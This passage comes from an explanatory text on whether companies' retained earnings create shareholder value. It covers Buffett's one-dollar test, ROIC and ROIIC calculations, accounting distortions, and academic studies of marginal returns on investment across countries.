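Holding the multiple constant can also mislead, because investors sometimes have good reason to pay more. If the brewery had spent its $400 on a plant due to open the next year, the plant would not yet have added to profit, and the higher multiple might be a fair estimate of what it would earn. Mauboussin and Callahan point out that market value reflects the investments investors expect a company to make as well as those it has already made. Price swings can also reflect changes in profitability rather than changes in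 investors' mood. *Trends in Corporate Profitability and Capital Costs* (Holland and Myers, 1977) covered all American companies outside finance and found that, from about 1955, changes in their market value followed changes in operating profitability much more closely than changes in the return investors required. The constant multiple is therefore best used as a second estimate. When it gives a very different answer from the raw ratio, as it does for the brewery, the owners need to find out why the multiple changed.

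### How long to measure

Re-rating matters less over a longer period. Suppose the brewery retains $100 a year at 5% for 20 years instead of four. It retains $2,000 in total, and its yearly profit rises to $200. If investors again pay $13.33 per dollar of profit, market value reaches $2,667, and the gain of $1,667 is 83 cents per dollar retained. The multiple changes by the same amount as before, but that is no longer enough to bring the gain up to a dollar per dollar retained.

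Berkshire's record shows the same effect. According to Berkshire Hathaway's *Berkshire's Performance vs. the S&P 500*, book value per share grew by 19.0% in 1968 and the share price by 77.8%. In 1970 book value grew by 12.0% and the price fell by 4.6%. Morningstar's *Would You Have Found Berkshire to Buy in 1975?* reports that the price grew by 21.6% a year over the company's first 50 years and book value by 19.4%. The average gap was therefore only about two percentage points a year. The article advises against basing any decisions on five-year returns.

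Hagstrom (2013), in *The Warren Buffett Way*, similarly says of the one-dollar test that the market follows the value of a business reasonably well over long periods, but prices can swing for other reasons in any single year. Even five years may be too short. Holland and Myers compared the market value of American companies' shares and debts with the cost of replacing their equipment and inventories. Companies as a group were worth 69 cents per dollar of replacement cost in 1949, $1.52 in 1965 and 80 cents in 1975. A company that invested no better than average would have looked excellent from 1949 to 1965 and poor from 1965 to 1975.

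The European companies' results swung faster. Fernández and Villanueva counted a company as creating value in a year if its shareholders earned more than their required return. By that standard, 89% of the companies created value in 1997, 2% in 2002 and 72% in 2003. The quality of their investments cannot have collapsed and recovered that quickly. For a single company, the starting date can turn a gain into a loss. Nokia's shareholders gained 356% from the beginning of 1997 to the end of 2004, but those who started at the beginning of 2000 lost 72%.

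Buffett had thought about this long before he wrote the one-dollar test. Morningstar's *5 Key Investing Themes From Warren Buffett’s Early Letters* quotes letters to his investment partners in which he preferred to judge his results over five years, ideally including both strong and weak markets. In January 1962 he called three years "a very minimal test of performance" and said the best test was a period at least that long in which the Dow Jones index ended close to where it began. Using such a period removes much of the market-wide re-rating without further arithmetic, although few periods may qualify. An unchanged index also does not guarantee an unchanged multiple, because interest rates and company profits may have changed.

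Very long periods have drawbacks too. Over 20 years, good investments from the first decade can hide bad ones from the second, and the managers who made the early investments may have left. A practical compromise is to calculate the ratio for every overlapping five-year and ten-year period and see whether the periods that fail the test cluster around a market crash or continue after prices recover. Using every period also prevents a company from picking a favorable starting date.

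### Growth that needed no new capital

Correcting for re-rating still attributes all of the brewery's extra profit to its retained earnings, though some of it might have come without them. If the brewery raised its beer prices along with other brewers, and this added $12 a year in profit without any new equipment, then only $8 of the extra $20 came from the $400 it retained, a return of 2%. At the original multiple of 10, the retained money added $80 of market value, or 20 cents per dollar.

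Buffett warned in 1984 that a strong core business can hide bad investments elsewhere in a company. When prices are rising, the core business can increase its profit with very little new capital. He compared the result to a golf event in which each team has one professional and several amateurs and counts only its best ball on each hole, so the professional keeps the score respectable however badly the amateurs play.

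No one can observe how much the brewery would have earned if it had paid out the $400, but an analyst can estimate it from the growth of similar companies that retained little, or from the results of each part of the business if the company publishes them. The estimate matters most for companies with strong brands or little competition. They can raise prices without losing many customers, so their ratios may be high for decades whatever they do with the money they keep.

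### The price the buyer paid

The ratio compares the gain in market value with retained profit and leaves out what an owner paid for the shares. Suppose a company earns $100 a year, retains all of it, and sells for 20 times earnings, or $2,000. A buyer who requires a 10% return needs a gain of $200 in the first year. Since the company retains only $100, its market value has to rise by $2 for each dollar retained. If it rises by only $1 for each dollar retained, the company still passes the test, but the buyer earns 5%.

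If a company retains all its profit, the buyer needs a gain in market value per retained dollar equal to the required return times the price-earnings multiple. For a required return of 10%, the gains needed are as follows.

| Price per dollar of yearly profit | Gain needed per dollar retained | Buyer's return if the ratio is one |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.50 | 20% |
| $10 | $1.00 | 10% |
| $20 | $2.00 | 5% |

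A company that pays a dividend has to create even more value with each dollar it keeps. If the $2,000 company pays out $50, the buyer still needs $150 from the $50 the company retains, or $3 per dollar.

The high price also makes the test easier for managers to pass. As long as investors keep paying 20 times earnings, a retained dollar that earns 5 cents a year adds a full dollar of market value, even though owners require 10 cents. Owners who sell before the multiple falls lose nothing, but those who stay hold a business that is reinvesting at half the required return. At five times earnings, a company that earns the required 10% on a retained dollar fails the test, because that dollar adds only 50 cents of market value. The company would probably do better to buy back its own shares, since each dollar spent on them buys 20 cents of yearly profit.

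Berkshire's own shares show how much the purchase price matters. According to The Rational Walk's *Warren Buffett on Berkshire’s Valuation*, a buyer at the closing price on 27 February 2015, which was 1.51 times book value, earned 13.4% a year over the next ten years. A buyer who had paid twice book value would have earned 10.2% a year from the same retained earnings.

### Comparing with an index

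Dividing a gain by retained profit also leaves out the cost of waiting. If the bakery from the earlier examples leaves $100 in its till for ten years, and investors trust it to pay the money out eventually, its market value may be $100 higher for the whole time. The ratio is then one, even though the owners have lost ten years of the 8% they could have earned elsewhere.

Comparing the owners' total return with an index's reveals this kind of loss. A brewery owner who started with $1,000 had $1,630 after four years, including dividends, a gain of 63%. If the S&P 500 returned 80% over the same four years, also including dividends, the owner would have done better in an index fund, despite the ratio of 1.5.

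An index can also help separate the brewery's own re-rating from the market's. The brewery's multiple rose by a third. If the index's price per dollar of earnings also rose by a third, the brewery's managers probably had little to do with the increase. Subtracting the index's full percentage rise in price from the brewery's would overcorrect, because part of the index's rise comes from profits that its companies retained and invested.

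The choice of dates still matters in an index comparison. Berkshire failed its reworded test for 2009–13, but Fortune's *In a first, Buffett gets beat by the S&P 500* (2014) reported that its book value had grown faster than the index over the six years 2008–13. The longer period includes the 2008 crash, when Berkshire's book value fell much less than the index.

A company can beat an index and still lose its shareholders money. The Euro Stoxx 50, the index of the European companies in Fernández and Villanueva's study, lost 36% in 2002, so a company whose shares lost 30% would have beaten it. Fernández and Villanueva avoid this problem by using a required return, which is the interest rate on long-term government bonds plus an allowance for risk. In 2004, 38 of the 50 companies gave their shareholders a positive return, but only 29 exceeded the required return. The weakness of this standard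 is that someone has to choose the allowance for risk, while an index's return can simply be looked up.

### Average dollars and the latest dollars

Mauboussin and Callahan examined whether the market rewards good use of capital as the test assumes. In a chart they called the one-dollar test, they plotted two figures for each of the 500 largest American companies by 2022 sales, excluding finance and real estate. The first was the company's return on all invested capital minus its cost of capital. The second was its enterprise value (debt plus the market value of its shares, minus cash) per dollar of that capital.

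The correlation between excess return and value per dollar was 0.58, where zero means no straight-line relationship and one means a perfect one. It rose to 0.78 when the analysts added the sales growth that forecasters expected over the next two years. Squaring these figures shows that excess return alone accounts for about 34% of the differences in value per dollar, while excess return and expected growth together account for about 61%. Mauboussin and Callahan concluded that the market does a decent job of recognizing companies that earn more than their cost of capital. The increase also fits the brewery example, since investors pay for growth they expect as well as for what past investments already earn.

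The chart is good evidence that market value is connected to returns on capital, but it covers one year and does not measure what any company's retained earnings added. Both figures include all the capital in the business, some of it decades old, so the chart shares the weakness of Berkshire's replacement test. For example, a company that has invested $1,000 at 30%, with a 10% cost of capital, earns $300 and is worth $3,000. If it then retains $200 and invests it at 5%, it adds $10 of profit and $100 of value, or 50 cents per dollar retained. The company would then be worth $3,100 on $1,200 of capital, or $2.58 per dollar, and would still be among the best on the chart.

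Even at a well-run company, the value created by the latest dollar invested will differ from the average. Economists use the letter q for the ratio of market value to the replacement cost of assets. Holland and Myers describe a firm that buys machines until the next one would be worth only its price. The earlier machines were all worth more than they cost, so the firm's average q is above one, but the q of the last machine is exactly one. If the firm kept buying because its average q was high, it would lose money.

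The economist James Tobin reasoned that firms will invest as long as each dollar they spend raises their market value by more than a dollar, which is nearly the one-dollar test. Because the value of the latest dollar is hard to observe, he approximated it with q, the average market value per dollar of capital. Salinger and Summers (1983), in *Tax Reform and Corporate Investment*, explain that this approximation assumes that new equipment is interchangeable with old, that doubling a firm's inputs doubles its output, and that the firm earns nothing extra from market power or from assets, such as research, that its measured capital leaves out. They estimated q for 30 large companies in 1978 and got 3.08 for IBM and 0.36 for United States Steel. They noted that high values probably also reflect intangible assets, so IBM's figure does not mean that its next dollar of equipment would have been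 worth $3.

The average can also be too low. A sharp rise in energy prices can reduce the value of a factory full of machines that use a lot of fuel, while making new, efficient machines more profitable. The company's shares might then sell for well under a dollar per dollar of capital even though its next investment would be worth far more than it cost. Consolidated Edison's owners in the 1970s could not tell from the share price alone whether they were in that position, because they also needed to know how much profit the utility's newest investments were adding.

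## Measuring the return on reinvested capital

A company's accounts can show how much profit its new investments have added. This measure doesn't use the share price, so it isn't affected by changes in the multiple of earnings that investors pay, and it works for a division or a family firm whose shares never trade. Mauboussin and Callahan's *Capital Allocation* (2022) treats the share price as only a rough guide to a company's performance, since interest rates, expected inflation and investors' appetite for risk can move it more than the company's own results do.

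The return must be measured on what the company spent, not on what investors would now pay for the result. *ROC, ROIC and ROE* (Damodaran, 2007) gives the example of a $50 million project that earns $10 million a year forever. If investors require 10%, the project has a market value of $100 million. Dividing the profit by the $50 million cost gives a return of 20%, which correctly shows a good investment. Dividing it by the market value gives 10%, as it would for any fairly priced project, good or bad. A growing company's market value also includes the expected value of investments it has not yet made. In 2007 Google had an operating profit of about $3 billion, a book value of $15 billion and a market value of about $150 billion, so its return was 20% on book value and 2% on market value.

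### From the accounts to ROIC

NOPAT, or net operating profit after taxes, is what a company would earn if it had no debt and no spare cash. Invested capital is the money the business needs to operate, whether it came from lenders or owners. ROIC, the return on invested capital, is NOPAT divided by invested capital.

A hypothetical dairy sells $1,000 of cheese in Year 2 and spends $800 on milk, wages, depreciation and other operating costs, leaving an operating profit of $200. Tax at 25% would take $50, so net operating profit after tax (NOPAT) is $150. The dairy also pays $20 of interest on a bank loan, which reduces its reported profit to $135. If the owners had supplied all the money themselves, reported profit would have been $150, but NOPAT would have been the same. NOPAT therefore allows a fair comparison between a company that borrows and one that doesn't.

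| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | | $200 | $208 |
| Tax at 25% | | $50 | $52 |
| NOPAT | | $150 | $156 |
| Working capital at year end | $140 | $150 | |
| Buildings and equipment at year end | $760 | $850 | |
| Invested capital at year end | $900 | $1,000 | |

Working capital is the unsold cheese, the money customers owe and the cash the dairy needs from day to day, minus what it owes its suppliers. Adding buildings and equipment, after depreciation, gives invested capital of $1,000 at the end of Year 2. Debt and equity give the same figure. The $400 bank loan plus the owners' book value of $700 makes $1,100, and subtracting the $100 of cash that the dairy does not use leaves $1,000.

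ROIC in Year 3 is $156 ÷ $1,000, or 15.6%. The calculation uses capital from the start of the year because, as Damodaran explains, money invested during a year has usually not begun to earn by year-end. Some analysts use the average of the opening and closing figures instead.

Leaving out spare cash gives a clearer picture of the cheese business, but it can hide what happened to retained earnings. If the dairy kept another $500 and left it in the bank, its ROIC would not change. In *Return on Invested Capital*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2022) calculated that Microsoft's ROIC in fiscal 2022 was 49% counting only $4 billion of its cash, and 29% counting all $105 billion. They prefer to exclude spare cash and judge separately how managers use it. A test of retained earnings needs that separate judgment because the cash in the bank is money the owners did not receive.

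### The return on the newest capital

ROIC averages old and new investments. ROIIC, the return on incremental invested capital, compares only the changes:

ROIIC = (this year's NOPAT − last year's NOPAT) ÷ (capital at the end of last year − capital at the end of the year before)

The one-year lag gives new capital time to produce a profit. The dairy added $100 of capital during Year 2, and its NOPAT rose by $6 in Year 3, so its ROIIC is 6%. If the extra $6 continues forever and the cost of capital is 10%, the $100 investment is now worth $60. Yet ROIC fell only from 16.7% to 15.6%, which still looks healthy. Damodaran notes that a large company can make poor investments for several years before its average return falls noticeably.

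The formula counts the whole change in profit as the return on the new capital, which is right only if the old capital earns the same as before. Suppose a competitor opened nearby and took $6 of yearly profit from the dairy's existing business. The new $100 would then have earned $12 a year, not the $6 the formula gives, and would have been a good investment.

Rising prices cause the opposite error, making the return on reinvested capital look too high. Berkshire Hathaway's 2007 letter describes See's Candies, which a Berkshire company bought in 1972. By 2007 the capital See's needed had grown from $8 million to $40 million, and its yearly profit before tax had grown from less than $5 million to $82 million, a gain of about $2.40 a year for each dollar of added capital. But the weight of candy sold had only about doubled, while sales per pound had risen from about $1.90 to $12.40. Most of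 the extra profit came from customers' willingness to pay more, which the added $32 million did not create.

The letter contrasts See's with FlightSafety, a pilot-training company that has to keep buying simulators, some of which cost more than $12 million. Between 1996 and 2007, FlightSafety added $509 million of fixed assets and $159 million of yearly profit before tax, a return of 31%. This figure is probably a better guide to what another dollar would earn, since the company could not have grown without the simulators.

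### What growth is worth

The return on new capital determines whether growth makes a company more or less valuable. Suppose a company will have NOPAT of $100 next year and wants it to grow by 4% a year. It needs another $4 of profit for the following year. If new capital earns 12%, the company has to invest $4 ÷ 0.12, or $33.33, and can send the other $66.67 to its lenders and owners. That payment also grows by 4% a year. The present value of a payment that grows forever is next year's payment divided by the cost of capital minus the growth rate. With g for growth, this gives:

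Value of the business = next year's NOPAT × (1 − g/ROIIC) ÷ (cost of capital − g)

At a cost of capital of 8%, the business is worth $66.67 ÷ 0.04, or about $1,667. The table shows its value at other rates of growth and return.

| ROIIC | No growth | 2% growth | 4% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $1,250 | $1,389 | $1,667 |
| 8% | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 5% | $1,250 | $1,000 | $500 |

Growth adds no value when new capital earns exactly the 8% that investors require, and it destroys value when new capital earns only 5%. At 5%, the company has to reinvest $80 of its $100 to gain the same $4 a year, which is worth only $4 ÷ 0.08, or $50. Each reinvested dollar is worth only 62.5 cents, which fails the one-dollar test. The company loses $30 of value in the first year and slightly more every year after that. The present value of these losses is $750, the difference between $1,250 and $500.

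The company's reported growth would not reveal the problem. Profit rises by 4% a year whether ROIIC is 12% or 5%, so after ten years it is 48% higher in both cases. Mauboussin and Callahan (2020) point out in *The Math of Value and Growth* that a company earning less than its cost of capital on new investments destroys more wealth the faster it grows. They say this often happens with acquisitions, when the buyer promises higher sales and earnings but its share price falls.

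The formula assumes that growth and returns stay the same forever, and it gives no meaningful value if growth equals or exceeds the cost of capital. For faster-growing companies, Mauboussin and Callahan instead forecast 15 years of investment and then assume that growth adds no more value, because competitors eventually push the return on new investments down towards the cost of capital. With 10% growth and a cost of capital of 6.7%, they find that a company is worth about 32 times its earnings if ROIIC is 20%, and about 15 times if ROIIC is 6.7%.

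The calculations above use a forecast ROIIC, and ROIIC calculated from a company's past accounts is a rougher measure. In *Return on Invested Capital*, Mauboussin and Callahan warn against treating the historical figure as a true return or comparing it with the cost of capital. They say it overstates the economic return when it is above the cost of capital and understates it when it is below. By that reasoning, the dairy's 6% still suggests a bad investment, but the loss may be smaller than the $40 calculated above. Mauboussin and Callahan prefer to find the rate at which the present value of a company's profits equals the present value of its investments. That requires forecasting both, so it lacks ROIIC's main advantage, that anyone can calculate it from published accounts.

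### A strong core business can hide bad investments

ROIIC excludes old capital, but it still averages all the company's recent investments together. Suppose a company puts $50 of new capital into its core business and $150 into other ventures, and investors require a 10% return.

| | New capital | Added yearly profit | Return | Value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core business | $50 | $30 | 60% | $300 |
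| Other ventures | $150 | $3 | 2% | $30 |
| Whole company | $200 | $33 | 16.5% | $330 |

The overall return of 16.5% is well above 10%, and the $200 has created $330 of value, or $1.65 per dollar, so the company passes the one-dollar test. But the $150 in other ventures is worth only $30. If the company had paid out that $150, its owners would now have $150 in cash and a core investment worth $300, a total of $120 more than they have.

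In his 1984 letter, Buffett told shareholders not to rely on comparing total added earnings with total added capital. This comparison is most likely to mislead in excellent businesses, because they usually produce far more cash than they can reinvest at high returns. See's earned $1.35 billion before tax between 1972 and 2007 and needed to keep only $32 million of it. Its parent used the rest to pay taxes and buy other businesses. If See's had been independent, its managers would have had to find some other use for the money or pay it out.

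Buffett wrote that many companies with good overall returns had spent much of their retained earnings badly, usually by paying high prices for mediocre businesses. Their managers would report what they had learned from the latest failure and then make more bad investments. He thought owners would do better if such a company kept only what its best business could use and spent the rest on dividends or repurchases. He also wanted owners to hold managers responsible for the bad investments, no matter how profitable the whole company was.

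An owner who wants to know whether the company should keep its next $150 needs the return on the other ventures, not the 16.5%.

### What distorts the figures

Many investments take longer than a year to earn anything. Suppose a company spends $100 a year for three years on a factory, which opens in the fourth year and adds $45 a year to NOPAT. ROIIC is zero in the second and third years and 45% in the fourth, although the factory earns 15% on the $300 it cost. Mauboussin and Callahan describe a similar problem with a successful new restaurant. Its ROIC is very low on opening day, when it has cost $1 million and earned almost nothing, and becomes extremely high once the restaurant is busy and the accountants have depreciated most of its equipment. The owners can't judge from either figure whether the restaurant was worth opening.

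Depreciation can change the measured return even when the business doesn't change. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, lasts ten years and brings in $200 of cash a year, ignoring tax. If the company deducts $100 of depreciation each year, the machine earns an annual profit of $100. Its ROIC is 10% in the first year, on $1,000 of capital, and 100% in the tenth, on $100. The actual return over the machine's life is about 15% a year. If the company assumes that the machine will last 20 years, it deducts only $50 a year, and the first year's ROIC rises to 15%. But when the machine wears out after ten years, the accounts still show $500 of capital that no longer exists.

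The company then has to write off the $500, which creates another distortion. Write-offs remove failed investments from the capital on which managers have to earn a return. In Damodaran's example, a company invests $10 billion and earns $500 million a year, or 5%. If it writes off half the investment, the return rises to 10%, although the investment is as poor as before. Write-offs can inflate ROIIC in the same way. If a company invests $100 and writes off $60 of older assets, its capital grows by only $40, so a $4 increase in NOPAT looks like a 10% return when the new money has earned 4%.

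Correcting ROIC for an acquisition write-off means adding the written-off amount back to capital, because shareholders paid for the acquisition. Microsoft wrote off $11.3 billion after buying the advertising company aQuantive and Nokia's phone business. Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that adding this amount back would reduce Microsoft's 2022 ROIC by about 3.5 percentage points.

Acquisitions also raise the question of how to count goodwill, the part of the purchase price that accountants can't assign to identifiable assets such as factories or patents. Procter & Gamble bought the razor maker Gillette for $57 billion. Damodaran calculates that Procter & Gamble's ROIC in 2006 was 10.6% with all its goodwill included and 26.2% without it. He argues for an intermediate figure of 18.7%, because some of the goodwill was for investments that Gillette had not yet made and that could not yet earn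 a profit. The return without goodwill helps show how profitable razors and soap are. But a test of retained earnings has to count the full price, because owners gave up all of it, including the part paid for growth that managers still have to deliver.

Even at a fair price, an acquisition usually makes ROIIC look bad at first, because the whole cost enters invested capital immediately while many of the benefits arrive over several years. When Microsoft agreed in 2022 to buy Activision Blizzard for $69 billion, Mauboussin and Callahan expected the deal to raise Microsoft's invested capital by around 40%. They recommend comparing the purchase price with the present value of the cash the acquisition should produce, including any savings from combining the businesses.

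Research is usually missing from invested capital. American accounting rules have treated most of it as an expense since the 1970s, so it lowers profit in the year a company pays for it and adds nothing to recorded capital, even if it leads to a product that sells for decades. When Mauboussin and Callahan counted all of Microsoft's research, 70% of its marketing and 20% of its administrative spending as investments, NOPAT rose from $70 billion to $80 billion, but average invested capital rose from $143 billion to $233 billion, so ROIC fell from 49% to 34%. The adjustment can also raise the return, as in Damodaran's calculation for the biotechnology company Amgen, whose 2006 return rose from 15.7% to 18.8%.

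The treatment of goodwill and research can change a company's measured ROIC by more than the difference between a good company and an average one. Microsoft's ROIC for the same year ranges from 34% to 94% depending on these choices. Anyone comparing two periods or two companies has to make the same choices for both.

### Longer periods and results by division

Measuring over three or five years reduces the effect of delays. Three-year ROIIC divides the three-year rise in NOPAT by the three-year rise in capital, again with a one-year lag. For the factory that took three years to build, it gives $45 ÷ $300, or the correct 15%.

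A longer period also reduces the chance of a tiny or negative change in capital, which can make the ratio meaningless. Damodaran's yearly figures for the computer maker Dell, which use profit before tax and no lag, include both problems. In 2003 Dell's operating profit rose by $373 million while its invested capital fell by $917 million. That is an excellent result, but the ratio is −41%. In 2007 operating profit fell by $1.2 billion and capital fell by $2.4 billion, which gives a healthy-looking ratio of 50%. When capital shrinks, it is better to examine the two changes separately.

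Owners need results by division to find bad ventures hidden by a strong core business, because measuring over a longer period doesn't reveal them. Mauboussin and Callahan cite an estimate by the consulting firm Marakon that, in many companies, half of the invested capital accounts for all of the value created. Public companies have to publish some information about their divisions, but often not enough to calculate a return. Microsoft, for instance, reports sales and operating profit for three divisions, but an analyst has to estimate how much capital each one uses. The analyst can start with similar independent companies, and the estimates have to add up to the capital of the whole company.

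Division figures can still mislead, because a company decides how to split shared costs among its divisions and can put a disappointing acquisition in the same division as its most profitable business. If the company in the earlier example reported the $50 and the $150 as one division, an owner would learn little.

### Following each year's spending separately

A company can avoid many of these problems by treating each year's investments as a separate group and recording what that group earns as it ages. Suppose the dairy spends $100 a year opening cheese shops. The table shows each group's yearly profit.

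| Shops opened in | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $2 | $8 | $14 | $15 |
| Year 2 | $2 | $7 | $10 | |
| Year 3 | $1 | $4 | | |
| Year 4 | $0 | | | |

Total profit from the shops rises from $2 in Year 2 to $10, $22 and $29 in the following years. ROIIC here is each year's rise in profit divided by the $100 the dairy spent the year before. It goes from 8% in Year 3 to 12% in Year 4, even though each new group of shops is doing worse than the previous one did at the same age. Of the $12 increase in profit in Year 4, $11 came from older shops attracting more customers, and only $1 came from the $100 spent the year before. ROIIC doesn't fall until Year 5, when it drops to 7%. By then the dairy has opened another group of shops, which have earned nothing in their first year.

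The table also helps the dairy avoid judging slow investments too early. The Year 1 shops earned only 2% after one year, which would have looked like failure on its own, but they earned 15% after four. If a later group earns as little at first, the dairy can compare it with the Year 1 shops before deciding whether to close it.

The figures have to be actual profits. Damodaran would ideally measure a company's newest investments from the expected cash flows of each project, but he notes that outsiders can't see these forecasts and that companies tend to make them too optimistic. Actual profits can also make new projects look better than they are. If a new shop takes $5 of yearly profit from an older one nearby, the table counts that $5 as profit from the new group, even though the dairy was already earning it. The company should deduct such losses from the new group's profit and check that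 the profits of all the groups add up to the total in its accounts.

Outsiders can usually see only what a company spends on research. To estimate Amgen's research capital, Damodaran added up ten years of research budgets, after reducing each by 10% of its original amount for every year that had passed. He also calculated a return of about 28% on the research by taking the latest year's research spending, subtracting that year's reduction in the value of earlier research, and dividing the result by the value of past research. This calculation includes no profit from any drug, so a sudden increase in the research budget would raise the "return" even if the research discovered nothing.

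McNichols, Rajan and Reichelstein (2014), in *Conservatism Correction for the Market-To-Book Ratio and Tobin’s q*, group investments by year to correct the recorded capital of American companies. In their model, each year's investment starts producing after a delay and stops at the end of its useful life. With a two-year delay and a ten-year life, this year's output depends on what the company invested between two and ten years ago.

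The model values each group by what it can still produce. At a 10% cost of capital, a $1,000 machine that produces the same amount every year for ten years would be worth about $617 after five years. Ordinary accounts, which deduct the same amount each year, would show $500. The model also adds back research and similar spending that the accounts recorded as costs.

McNichols and colleagues found that the ratio of corrected capital to recorded capital was on average about two-thirds of the ratio of market value to book value. For example, a company with a market value of $3 per dollar of book value might have $2 of corrected capital per dollar of book value, and so a market value of only $1.50 per dollar invested. The ratio of market value to corrected capital also predicted companies' future investment better than the ratio of market value to book value. The researchers had no record of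 the profit that each year's investments produced. Companies rarely have to publish one, so owners who want it generally have to ask the managers who made the investments.

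## What large samples of companies show

Economists have estimated what new investments earn by comparing hundreds or thousands of companies. These studies have to relate earnings growth to the amount of money the companies kept, because retaining more profit should itself produce faster growth. *Marginal Returns in Small and Large Companies* (1991) points out that a company reinvesting most of its profit should increase its earnings per share faster than one paying most of it out, other things being equal.

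### Reinvested cash that earned 3% to 4.6%

Baumol, Heim, Malkiel and Quandt published the best-known early estimate in *Earnings Retention, New Capital and the Growth of the Firm* (1970). They used regression, a method of finding the line that best fits a set of data, to see how the amount each company invested in one period was related to the change in its profit in a later one. If companies that reinvested an extra $100 later earned an extra $4 a year, the estimated return was 4%.

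*Rates of return on corporate investment* (Mueller and Reardon, 1993) reports estimated returns of 3.0% to 4.6% on reinvested cash. Returns on money raised from lenders and new shareholders were significantly higher. Over the same period, shareholders could have earned 13% to 18% by holding the whole stock market. If owners had required those returns, each reinvested dollar would have been worth only about 17 to 35 cents. The results seemed to support the theory that managers expand their companies too much, and that plenty of cash makes this easier.

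Friend and Husic (1973) and Brealey, Hodges and Capron (1976) disputed the finding, while other researchers supported it. Mueller and Reardon called the debate inconclusive and raised two objections to the 1970 study's method. It used accounting profits, which can differ greatly from economic returns, and the researchers had to choose how long to wait for an investment to raise profit. If a factory takes three years to build, a shorter wait gives a return of zero. But after a long wait, other events will have affected profits too.

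### Using market value instead of profit

Mueller and Reardon used market values instead of profits, which brought their method close to the one-dollar test. They studied 699 large American companies from 1970 to 1988. Like Buffett, they reasoned that a company should invest a dollar only if the investment is worth at least a dollar to shareholders.

An amount I that earns r forever is again worth I × r/i, where i is the return investors require. The company's market value at the end of a year is then made up as follows:

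Market value at end = market value at start + value of the year's investment − loss of value on existing capital + market error

The loss of value is what would happen to the company's market value if it invested nothing while its machines wore out and customers forgot its advertising. The market error is the amount by which investors misjudge the company. Adding up all the years and rearranging gives the average value created per dollar invested:

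Average r/i = (rise in market value + loss of value on existing capital) ÷ total investment

This leaves out the market errors, which Mueller and Reardon expected to roughly cancel out over a long period. Total investment includes retained profit, depreciation, new debt, money raised from new shares, advertising and research.

Suppose a brewery with no debt has a market value of $1,000. In one year it deducts $60 of depreciation and $40 of advertising from its profit, pays a dividend and retains $50. It does no research and raises no outside money. The one-dollar test counts only the $50, but Mueller and Reardon's method counts $150 of investment. They assumed that existing capital loses 10% of its value a year, which is $100 here.

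| Rise in market value | Gain per dollar retained | Mueller and Reardon's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.00 | 0.67 |
| $25 | $0.50 | 0.83 |
| $50 | $1.00 | 1.00 |
| $100 | $2.00 | 1.33 |

Both measures equal one at the same point because the assumed $100 loss equals the depreciation and advertising deducted in the accounts. At other points, Mueller and Reardon's ratio is closer to one, since most of the $150 only maintains what the brewery already has. In this example, a ratio as high as 0.83 means the owners have lost half of what the brewery retained.

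The result also depends on the 10% assumption. If the brewery's capital really lost 6% a year, a $50 rise in market value would give a ratio of 0.73 instead of one. Mueller and Reardon thought 10% was reasonable for equipment and research, too low for advertising, and too high for advantages such as a famous brand. They cited Coca-Cola, Kellogg's and Kodak as brands whose advantages seemed to last indefinitely. For companies like these, the 10% assumption makes new investment look better than it is.

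Critics had accused American managers of investing too much in obsolete technology, investing too little in risky long-term projects, and making too many unprofitable mergers. Mueller and Reardon concluded that the returns of the 699 companies they studied were consistent with this view.

Their method still doesn't fully remove the effects of re-rating, because it depends on the first and last market values. Holland and Myers put the market value of American companies at $1.27 per dollar of replacement cost in 1969 and 94 cents in 1970. Starting from the higher figure would lower the measured return of almost every company. Studying 699 companies averages out each company's luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of a change in prices that affects them all.

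### The same approach in 61 countries

Gugler, Mueller and Yurtoglu (2003), in *Corporate Governance and the Returns on Investment*, applied the approach to 19,010 non-financial companies from 1985 to 2000. To reduce the effect of market swings, they compared each company with the average for its country in the same year. They also estimated the loss of value on existing capital for each industry instead of assuming 10%.

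Suppose two companies in the same industry, country and year each have a market value of $1,000, and one invests $100 more. If companies that invest the extra $100 typically gain $74 more in market value, each extra dollar of investment has created 74 cents. The researchers called this ratio marginal q. They grouped countries by the origin of their legal systems, because earlier research had found that some systems protect shareholders better than others.

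| Country group | Value created per dollar invested |
|---|---|
| English legal origin | $1.02 |
| Scandinavian legal origin | $0.78 |
| German legal origin | $0.74 |
| French legal origin | $0.59 |
| Former communist countries in Europe | $0.64 |
| Five African countries | $0.77 |
| China | $0.45 |

The first group includes the United States, which supplied 8,591 of its 13,557 companies. Within the group, each dollar invested created $1.16 of value in Canada, for example, but only 85 cents in Great Britain and 78 cents in Hong Kong. Each dollar invested created significantly less than a dollar of value in 10 of the 20 countries with English or Scandinavian legal origins, and in 20 of the 27 countries in a group that combines China with countries of German or French legal origin.

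These figures depend on investors judging companies correctly on average. Gugler and colleagues saw no reason why investors in some countries should persistently undervalue good investments, since they would eventually see the profits and correct their mistake. That argument is reasonable over several decades but weaker over 16 years. Using data up to 1996, Mueller and Yurtoglu had found ratios above one in Hong Kong, Malaysia, Thailand and Japan. With four more years of data, which included the Asian financial crisis, all four ratios fell below one. The crisis may have exposed bad investments or lowered the price of good ones, and we can't tell which from market values.

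The researchers also separated investment by where the money came from, which helps explain the 1970 result. In companies whose total investment created less than a dollar per dollar, borrowed money earned the most. Where legal systems had English or German origins, reinvested cash earned the least. This fits the idea that managers are more careful with money they must repay. Because the researchers had sorted the companies by overall results, every source of money would be expected to do badly in the weaker group, but the sorting doesn't explain why borrowed money did best.

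At the stronger companies, each dollar of reinvested cash created more than a dollar of value, as did each dollar raised from new debt or new shares. Some of the ratios were so high that the researchers thought shareholders would have gained from more investment. Forcing every company to pay out more would therefore have harmed some owners. *The Impact of Corporate Governance on Investment Returns* (2003), by the same three economists, suggests that differences in corporate governance also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about which source of money earned the most.

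Reinvested cash created more value where owners had better information. In the English and German groups, the gap between countries with strong and weak accounting standards was roughly 50 cents per dollar reinvested. Part of this gap could come from measurement, because random errors in reported profits lower the estimated return. Companies with poor accounts may therefore have earned higher returns than estimated.

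The study also tested whether managers invest better when they own shares. For American companies whose managers owned almost none, the predicted ratio was 0.95. It rose to 1.21 when managers owned 22% and fell to 0.92 at 68%. The researchers attribute the rise to managers with some shares gaining from good investments, and the fall to managers with very large holdings no longer having to fear a takeover or dismissal. *Institutional Ownership and the Returns on Investment* (Bjuggren, Eklund and Wiberg, 2008) used marginal q to study Swedish listed companies and found that institutional owners, both domestic and foreign, improved performance.

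### A more favorable estimate

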